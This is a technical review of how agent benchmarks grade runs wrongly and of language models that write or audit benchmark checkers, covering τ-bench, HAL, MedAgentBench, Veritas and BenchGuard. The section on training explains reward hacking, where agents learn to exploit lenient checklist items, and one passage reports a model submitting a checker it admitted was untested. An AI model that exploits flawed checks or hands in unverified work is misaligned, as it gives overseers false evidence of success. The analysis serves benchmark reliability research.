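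Despite the overall tie, Generalist still trails Tool-Calling with seven of the nine models, though usually by less than before. With OpenAI's o3, Generalist's score rose from 20% to 38%, compared with 49% for Tool-Calling. Only with Gemini 2.0 Flash did Generalist move from behind Tool-Calling to ahead of it. Each model had only one or two runs per task, so small gaps could be due to chance.

HAL had already withdrawn a third scaffold's results over a problem that correct grading would not have fixed. According to HAL's leaderboard page, *TAU-bench Airline*, the scaffold's worked examples included tasks from the test.

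### The grader's actions in the agent's record

τ-bench's grader adds the reference actions it replays to the same list as the agent's own, and HAL saved that list as the record of what the agent did. Liu compared it with the tool calls in the models' original output and found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records.

In 58 of these records, the agent had made no tool calls, but the saved list showed the complete reference solution. Someone studying how agents solve the tasks, or training a new model on the records, would mistake these 58 for perfect runs.

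Deleting the reference actions from the end of each list doesn't remove all of them. When a Generalist run transferred the customer to a human, the grader ran immediately and the scaffold then added its closing message, which left the reference actions in the middle of the list. Liu's first audit missed 73 such runs, and he later published a correction.

The mixed records also make scores harder to verify. For tasks with at least two reference actions that don't end the run, replaying the unedited saved lists reproduced the recorded score only 70% of the time. This rose to 92% after Liu removed the grader's actions.

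Liu found a similar problem in HAL's cost figures. The software sometimes logged one model call at two levels and counted both entries. This exactly doubled the reported usage in 70 of the 134 runs with logs, but left 46 unaffected. One set of airline runs was reported to cost $149.98 but actually cost $74.99. Because only some figures were inflated, cost comparisons between agents were also wrong.

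### Old runs under a new grader

When developers correct a checker, they can apply it to saved runs instead of running every agent again. τ²-bench has a command for this, and Liu used it to compare several releases:

| Tasks | What changed | Effect on saved runs |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | The developers corrected the grading and warned that scores were no longer comparable | No pass became a fail, but 4 of 136 pairs of leaderboard entries changed order |
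| Airline | The developers changed the criteria for 14 tasks and listed the changes without such a warning | 77 of 800 verdicts changed, and models' scores moved by between −7 and +2.5 points |
| Telecom | The re-grading command set up the wrong environment for four files | The scores for those files fell by 59 to 82 points |

The banking and airline results show that even deliberate corrections can change a ranking. On the banking tasks, Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

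The telecom scores fell because the command mistakenly rebuilt the environment without the phone's tools. In these files, the agent had operated the phone itself, with no simulated customer. The command recognises such runs by the agent's name, but it checks for only one name, and these files used another. Without the tools, every replayed action on the phone failed, but the command only printed warnings and still produced a score. One file fell from 99% to 17%. Another file, which used the name the command recognises, kept its original score.

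Changing the type of grader can also have a large effect. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) re-scored saved τ-bench runs by comparing databases and, separately, by comparing tool calls. The choice of method moved scores by up to 16.9 points and reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Tools that report changes they never made

Even if the checker runs correctly on every attempt, it may depend on a faulty tool. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* audits 34 tools in four benchmarks. For three of the benchmarks, the auditors turned each tool's description into testable conditions: what must be true before the call, what the call should change and what it should leave alone. A program then called the tool in a fresh environment and compared the state before and after. For the fourth benchmark, the auditors read the code instead. They confirmed seven faults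 in tools and one in a set of graders.

The clearest case is MedAgentBench, the clinical benchmark whose tool reports successful changes to patient records without making any. Its developers chose this simplification and described it in their paper, but the agent's instructions don't mention it. Half of the 300 tasks call for an action, and the graders never check the patient's record for the requested change. Although no run changed a record, the published success rates on these tasks range from 0% to 71% across 12 models.

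AgentDojo has a banking tool that can make a scheduled payment recurring but can't stop it from recurring. If an agent tries to stop the recurrence, the tool returns a success message but leaves the payment unchanged. The effect on a score would depend on how the benchmark determines the correct state. If a developer wrote an assertion that the payment must no longer recur, every agent would fail. If the benchmark produced the reference state by replaying the reference actions, the payment would still recur in that state, and an agent that did nothing would pass. AgentDojo's reference solutions use the tool only to change amounts and recipients, so they never trigger this fault.

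Comparing two databases can't reveal a fault that affects both in the same way. In τ²-bench, the tool that cancels a reservation should return its seats to the flight but never does. The agent's run and the reference replay both use the faulty tool, so their databases still match. The fault would matter if a later step in the task needed one of those seats.

The audit shows that these faults exist, but not how much they changed published scores. The auditors replayed ten reference solutions from τ²-bench, and none triggered either of the two faults they were studying there. Their program also detected only 11 of the 51 faults they planted in real tools. They found seven of the eight confirmed faults by reading the code themselves, so a tool that passes the program's tests may still be faulty.

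### What to publish with a score

The HAL maintainers confirmed all three of Liu's findings within five weeks and added notes to the leaderboard. One note describes Generalist's airline scores as a lower bound that readers should not compare directly with Tool-Calling's. But the saved records are unchanged, and people who had already downloaded them won't see the notes. Liu recommends adding a machine-readable list of known errors to the data files.

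He also proposes publishing the share of runs that reached the grader. An entry of "30% success, 51% graded" would have alerted readers to the problem with Generalist. Masters and colleagues examined 50 widely used software projects for training or testing models and found none that reported failed or skipped runs beside the main score.

Excluding the ungraded runs would not solve the problem either, because they may differ from the graded ones. In a coding example from Masters and colleagues, one scaffold submitted nothing for 50 of 500 tasks, and another submitted nothing for four. Counting the missing submissions as failures put the scaffolds 15.6 points apart, while excluding them reduced the gap to 13.3. A benchmark should therefore state how it scores missing runs and how many there were, so readers can calculate the score both ways.

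To keep records usable, the software should label each action as the agent's, the simulated customer's or the grader's. The grader should replay the reference actions in a separate environment, or at least save them in a separate list. Masters and colleagues propose publishing the full record of each run, the scoring rule and a list of the information the rule doesn't use. Other researchers could then apply a different rule without rerunning the agents.

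Every score should also be published with the exact versions of the tasks and the grader. When developers re-grade old runs, Liu wants them to publish the verdicts that changed, and wants the software to stop if too many replayed actions give different results from the originals. That check would have prevented the false telecom scores. From release 2.0.0, τ²-bench shows old and new results on separate pages with a warning not to compare them.

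These measures would expose many errors in the surrounding software, but not checks that reject good work. To find those, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* recommends testing checkers on valid alternative solutions and publishing their wrong-fail rates. It also recommends releasing screenshots and tool replies with each run so that others can review the verdicts. When a tool is deliberately simplified, *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* recommends saying so in the agent's instructions and having the grader check the stored record instead of the tool's success message.

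## Checkers written by language models

Writing checkers by hand is slow. OSWorld's developers spent about two hours on each check, and each of TheAgentCompany's tasks took about 17 hours to build. That is manageable for a test with a few hundred tasks, but reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts tasks and software adjusts it towards the attempts that earn the most reward, can use thousands. At two hours each, 7,000 checks would take one person about seven years of full-time work. *Veritas* (Zhang et al.) also notes that tasks collected from real use mostly come without a checker. Several groups therefore have language models write the checkers.

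### From a task to test functions

*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, January 2026) describes a system that generates the environment and tasks as well as the checkers. A model first writes a Python program that stores the state and provides about 19 tools. A second model then chooses 100 tool calls to test the program, and a third judges whether each tool behaved correctly. Of 266 environments, the team kept the 191 that passed at least 85% of these tests. For each of these, a model invents starting data and writes tasks that fit it, producing about 7,000 tasks in all.

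The model writes each checker in two steps. It first turns the task into a checklist in which every item begins with "Has", gives exact values and can be settled by one true-or-false expression. It then writes a short function for each item that reads the final state and returns true or false. For the furniture-shop delivery, the result might look like this:

| Item | Test on the final state |
|---|---|
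| Has delivery D-204 moved to 11 December 2026 | The date of D-204 is 2026-12-11 |
| Has a $12.00 refund for D-204 | A refund with that delivery and amount exists |
| Has a message to customer C-17 | A message to C-17 exists and is not empty |

The reward is the share of functions that return true. When the task leaves a value open, such as the wording of a message, the function tests only that a suitable value is present. The checker functions for one task cost about 2.4 cents, so the functions for all 7,000 tasks cost roughly $170.

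The checklist covers only what the task asks for and has no closed-world rule, so an agent that also cancelled the customer's other order would still get the full reward. Song and colleagues support the functions' validity by showing that stronger models score higher on a sample of 50 tasks. But the models would rank the same even if every function wrongly failed a fixed share of good runs.

Training on these rewards still helped. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 38.2 on τ-bench before training, 41.4 after imitating a stronger model's runs, and 44.8 after reinforcement learning with the generated checkers. But the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, lost about a point during reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues suggest that small models are more easily misled by noisy rewards.

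### Checklist items as training rewards

*CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, February 2026) uses checklists in training without building an environment. One model simulates the replies of more than 5,000 tools, and a model judge reads the trajectory to decide which checklist items the agent has met. As with PayPal's proxy state, there is no independent record that could show a simulated tool's reply to be false.

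GPT-5 wrote the checklists from recorded conversations, at about $0.10 per conversation. Each item has a yes-or-no question, a condition for passing, a weight and a list of other items that must be met first. In one conversation, the payment for a van exceeds the user's $500 target, and one item's question is whether the agent suggested cheaper options instead of going ahead with a caption and hashtags. The reward for each turn is the total weight of the items met, and the run's reward is the average over its turns.

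A model with 8 billion parameters averaged 26.8% on τ²-bench after this training, compared with 18.4% when it had only imitated the same conversations. When the team rewarded each turn or each step separately, the agent learned faster at first, but its performance collapsed earlier and more severely than with one reward per run. The team thinks this happened because the judge's mistakes entered the training more often, so they kept the detailed items but combined them into a single reward.

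### Why a faulty item does more damage in training

In a test, a faulty checklist item shifts the score by no more than its weight, and developers can later correct the item and re-grade the saved runs. When the checklist is used for training, the faulty item also changes the agent, and correcting the item later does not undo that change.

Even an item with little weight can have a large effect. CM2 uses a common training method that compares several attempts at the same task. If R is the reward for one attempt:

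advantage = (R − average reward of the group) / spread of the rewards

The spread is usually the standard deviation. Training makes the agent's actions more likely if they came from attempts with a positive advantage, and less likely if the advantage was negative.

Suppose an agent makes four attempts at the furniture-shop delivery and all four succeed. In three it writes "Friday" to the customer, and in the fourth it writes "11 December", which the message item wrongly rejects. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.67, so the advantages are +0.58 for the first three attempts and −1.73 for the fourth. Training would steer the agent away from a good message. Making the item worth 1% of the reward would not help, because the rewards would be 1, 1, 1 and 0.99, and dividing by their smaller spread would give the same advantages.

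A fault that affects every attempt equally does less harm. If a checker fails all four attempts, they all get the same reward, so the agent learns nothing from the task rather than learning something wrong.

Wrong passes are the greater danger because training makes them more common. If one attempt in 20 earns a reward by exploiting a lenient checklist item, the agent becomes more likely to exploit it again. The wrong-pass rate can therefore be much higher at the end of training than when it was measured beforehand. Zhang and colleagues warn in *Veritas* that training against a flawed checker optimises for the flaw instead of the task, a problem known as reward hacking.

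### How well 19 models write checkers

In October 2026, Yin and colleagues used their planted solutions to test how well models write checkers. For each of 222 tasks, a model received the instruction and environment that an agent would get and had to write a program that passes every valid solution and fails every invalid one. The model could make up solutions to test its program, but it could not see the benchmark's own checker or the 4,993 hidden cases, of which 1,566 should pass and 3,427 should fail.

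The score is based on two percentages, each averaged over tasks:

score = valid solutions accepted + invalid solutions rejected − 100

A perfect checker scores 100, and one that always gives the same verdict scores 0. A missing verdict counts as an error. If every case gets a verdict, the score equals 100 × (1 − f − g), where f is the rate of wrong fails and g is the rate of wrong passes. These errors shrink the measured gap between two agents, and the score is then the percentage of the true gap that remains. With a score of 62, a true gap of ten points would look like about six.

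These are the five best models and the weakest, all with the same scaffold:

| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.5% | 96.3% | 52.9 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

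All 19 models were better at rejecting invalid solutions (79% to 96% rejected) than at accepting valid ones (21% to 70% accepted).

The scaffold made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 66.2 with Anthropic's Claude Code, the best of the 36 combinations tested. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26.2 with OpenAI's Codex, half its score with the common scaffold. Yin and colleagues generated only one set of checkers per combination, so small differences may be due to chance.

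The results were worst on the tasks closest to operational work:

| What the checker judges | Tasks | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 95 | 79.2% | 85.8% |
| Interactions or the resulting state | 80 | 27.7% | 85.2% |
| Changes to code | 47 | 40.2% | 90.6% |

The figures are averages over the 19 models. The state tasks come from τ²-bench, AppWorld and AgentDojo, and no model's checkers accepted even half of the valid solutions to them. To find out what had changed, the checkers had to replay a record of the agent's actions, or its code for AppWorld, in the environment rather than just compare two databases.

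A checker can also look secure just because it rejects most submissions. On the state tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's checkers accepted no attacks, but they accepted only 23% of the valid solutions.

### Checkers that reject everything

In the detailed records for nine models, 88% to 96% of each model's wrong fails came from checkers that failed every case they were given.

Yin and colleagues generated four more sets of checkers with GPT-6 Astra, using two scaffolds and two levels of reasoning effort. In each set of 222, between 68 and 75 checkers rejected everything, 123 to 135 accepted every valid solution, and only 16 to 23 accepted some valid solutions but not others. An average acceptance rate of two thirds therefore does not describe a typical checker. Running one correct solution through each checker would have exposed all those that rejected everything.

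One of these checkers was for a τ²-bench banking task in which the agent has to submit a customer's credit card application and record a reason for closing an account. GPT-6 Astra wrote a list of permitted tools so that the checker would reject unrelated changes. The list left out a tool that looks up the customer's past disputes, although the task allows it and using it changes nothing.

All nine valid solutions in the hidden set use that tool. The checker rejected every one as an "unrelated or unsupported mutation" without running any of them in the environment. Comparing the database before and after each run would have avoided the mistake.

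The model had tested its checker with a solution intended to be correct. This solution didn't use the missing tool, so the test could not have revealed the gap. The solution failed because the model had used up its 20 allowed runs in the environment and the checker couldn't replay the actions. The model wrote that it had not finished the test, but submitted the checker anyway.

### Why the models' own tests missed the faults

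Yin and colleagues found that 16 checkers wrongly failed solutions because the checkers imposed conditions that the tasks did not. In one retail task, the checker used a list of keywords to recognise office items. The list lacked "headphones", so the checker counted two items instead of three and rejected all nine valid solutions.

In eight of the 16 cases, the model submitted the checker before any solution it meant to be correct had passed. In the other eight, the model's trial solutions passed, but they all shared the assumption that made the checker wrong, so more trials of the same kind would not have helped. These cases were chosen to explain failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each problem is.

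The limit on runs caused part of the trouble, because the models used the same 20 runs to explore the environment and to test the checker. With the common scaffold, GPT-6 Astra exceeded the limit on four of 127 state and code tasks at low reasoning effort and on 77 at high effort. At high effort, it exceeded the limit on 30 of the 32 τ²-bench tasks before writing any of the checker. It scored 5.4 points lower on state tasks at high effort than at low effort.

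Another retail task shows how much a successful run can help. With Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 carried out the requested exchange itself and used the resulting database as its checker's reference. The checker accepted all nine valid solutions. With the common scaffold, the same model planned to replay an exchange it had never managed to carry out, and its checker accepted none of the nine.

### Giving the model more guidance

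Zhang and colleagues built Veritas, released in November 2026, to reduce such mistakes. It adds three things to OpenCode, an existing scaffold for coding agents:

- **A list of the evidence.** The model learns exactly what the checker will receive. For τ²-bench, this is the conversation and the database before and after the run.
- **A library of 19,603 rules.** These cover obligations in finance, law, banking and airline work that a task may leave unstated. The model looks up the ones that apply.
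- **Nine principles for writing checkers.** For example, the checker should test outcomes rather than methods, fail a run that does nothing, and be as loose as it can while still telling right from wrong.

In one airline task, a customer wants to use her full free baggage allowance. The airline's policy gives her one free bag because of her membership, but the model that writes the checker doesn't have that policy. With plain Claude Code, the model treated a basic economy ticket as including no free bags, so its checker rejected a correct booking. With the three additions, the model found a rule in the library that links the allowance to membership, and its new checker accepted the booking.

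The evidence list made a difference in a banking task that requires the agent to record an identity check. Zhang and colleagues removed that step from a correct run. The plain OpenCode checker still passed the run because the customer had given her date of birth in the conversation. The Veritas checker looked for a new record in the database, found none, and failed the run.

The team compared scaffolds by measuring how closely the generated checkers' verdicts matched those of the official checkers, using only tasks whose official checkers had passed the team's own tests. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If two checkers agree on 90% of runs and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.90 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.80. The team counted a missing verdict as a disagreement.

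Veritas scored 0.79 on τ²-bench. Seven plain scaffolds using the same model, GLM-5.2, scored between 0.16 and 0.73, with Claude Code the highest. Veritas's 0.06 lead over Claude Code could be noise, because two runs of plain Claude Code differed by 0.08. The team also developed its additions on the same τ²-bench tasks, and the library's airline rules come from other τ²-bench tasks.

Removing the additions one at a time gives a clearer picture of what they do:

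| Scaffold | Kappa on τ²-bench |
|---|---|
| Plain OpenCode | 0.56 |
| Veritas | 0.79 |
| Veritas without the evidence list | 0.73 |
| Veritas without the rule library | 0.47 |
| Veritas without the writing principles | 0.25 |

With the other additions but not the principles, the model did worse than with no additions. It wrote more conditions and rejected more correct runs. The additions also don't help every scaffold. Claude Code's kappa on τ²-bench fell slightly with them, from 0.73 to 0.69.

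These results look much better than those of Yin and colleagues on state tasks, but the test was easier. Veritas's checkers received both databases, so they did not have to reconstruct the final state. For each task, they judged an agent's run, the same run without its last database change, and an empty run, so they did not have to recognise a range of harmless variants.

On Terminal-Bench, which the team did not use to develop Veritas, kappa was only 0.47. On 97% of the tasks, the checkers rejected a run that did nothing, but they accepted the reference solution on only 45%.

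### Opposite mistakes

The official checkers that Zhang and colleagues audited, most of them written by people, had more faults that let bad work through. Part of the contrast may arise because people who write checkers by hand usually have a working solution to test them on, so they usually catch a checker that rejects everything. A model that has never completed the task has to guess what a correct result looks like, and can easily require one form when others are also correct.

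Strict checkers can still be useful for selecting training examples. On the state tasks, GPT-6 Astra's checkers accepted 31% of valid solutions and at most 1.9% of invalid ones. If the same rates held for an agent that succeeds in 60% of its runs, the checkers would pass about 19% of the runs, and about 4% of those passes would be wrong. But the training set would have no examples from tasks whose checkers reject everything, and few that use unusual methods the checkers don't recognise.

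At the average rates of all 19 models, up to 26% of the passes would be wrong. Choosing a strict checker is therefore not enough to ensure clean training data.

### Models that audit existing benchmarks

Models can also look for faults in benchmarks that people have already written. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) introduced BenchGuard, a tool for this. For each task, it gives a model the instruction, the reference solution, the grading code and the description of the environment, and prompts it to look for conflicts between them. For each suspected fault, the model reports the severity, its own confidence and the evidence.

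The team first audited ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that experts had reviewed several times. It found 12 faults that the benchmark's authors confirmed. In one task, the instruction specified one data file, but the reference solution used a different one. In another task, the instruction required molecules in a standard chemical notation, but the grading code searched for drug names.

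A fairer test of what the models miss comes from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Independent experts had revised 17 of 50 tasks, and Tu and colleagues divided their revisions into 24 separate issues. Five models then audited the 50 tasks:

| Model | Issues identified exactly, out of 24 | Suspected faults reported | Exact matches among reports on the revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 66 | 39% |
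| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 102 | 23% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 | 114 | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 43 | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 58 | 23% |
| All five together | 20 | 383 | not reported |

The five models together found 20 of the issues and came close on three more. All of them missed the last one, an ambiguous definition of a "frequency ratio". The audit cost less than $15, so using several models is affordable.

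The experts may have missed real faults, so the last column doesn't measure the models' precision (the share of their reports that are correct). In one task, the reference solution silently dropped two samples that the instruction never mentioned. All five models reported this but the experts did not, so the reports counted as unmatched.

Tu and colleagues reviewed the 272 unmatched reports by hand. They considered 24 to be strong candidates for real faults, and these covered five separate problems. The rest included warnings about the scoring, debatable scientific choices and minor wording issues. Sorting the reports took less than an hour.

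BenchGuard has not yet been tested on interactive tool-use benchmarks like τ²-bench, which Tu and colleagues left to future work. Its method could find a checklist that contradicts the task's instruction, but it would be less suited to finding faults that appear only when the software runs, such as the WorkArena flag that disappears when the page reloads.

### What people still have to review

Someone who knows the work has to decide what the task requires. A model that sees only the request can't know whether a refund needs the customer's consent or how many bags are free. If the policy is unclear, a second model may make the same guess as the first, so their agreement is weak evidence that the guess is right.

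People also need to confirm that the solution used to test a checker is correct. If a model wrote both the solution and the checker, both may contain the same mistake.

Yin and colleagues recommend tracing every condition in a checker to the instruction, a tool's description or a rule of the environment. The developer would then test each condition with one solution that varies something the task permits and another that breaks the requirement. In the banking task, a reviewer who compared the list of permitted tools with the task's own list would have found the missing lookup. The researchers have not measured how much this procedure improves checkers. They also want the software to report a failed replay separately from a failed requirement, so that no one mistakes a checker that couldn't run for a strict one.

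Nobody can review 7,000 checkers this closely. Developers can instead have several strong agents attempt every task, and have a person review the tasks where all attempts fail or all pass, since either result may point to a faulty checker. They should also review a random sample of the remaining tasks, because a checker that gives mixed verdicts can still be wrong. With a sample of 200, they could estimate the share of faulty checkers among those remaining tasks to within about seven percentage points.
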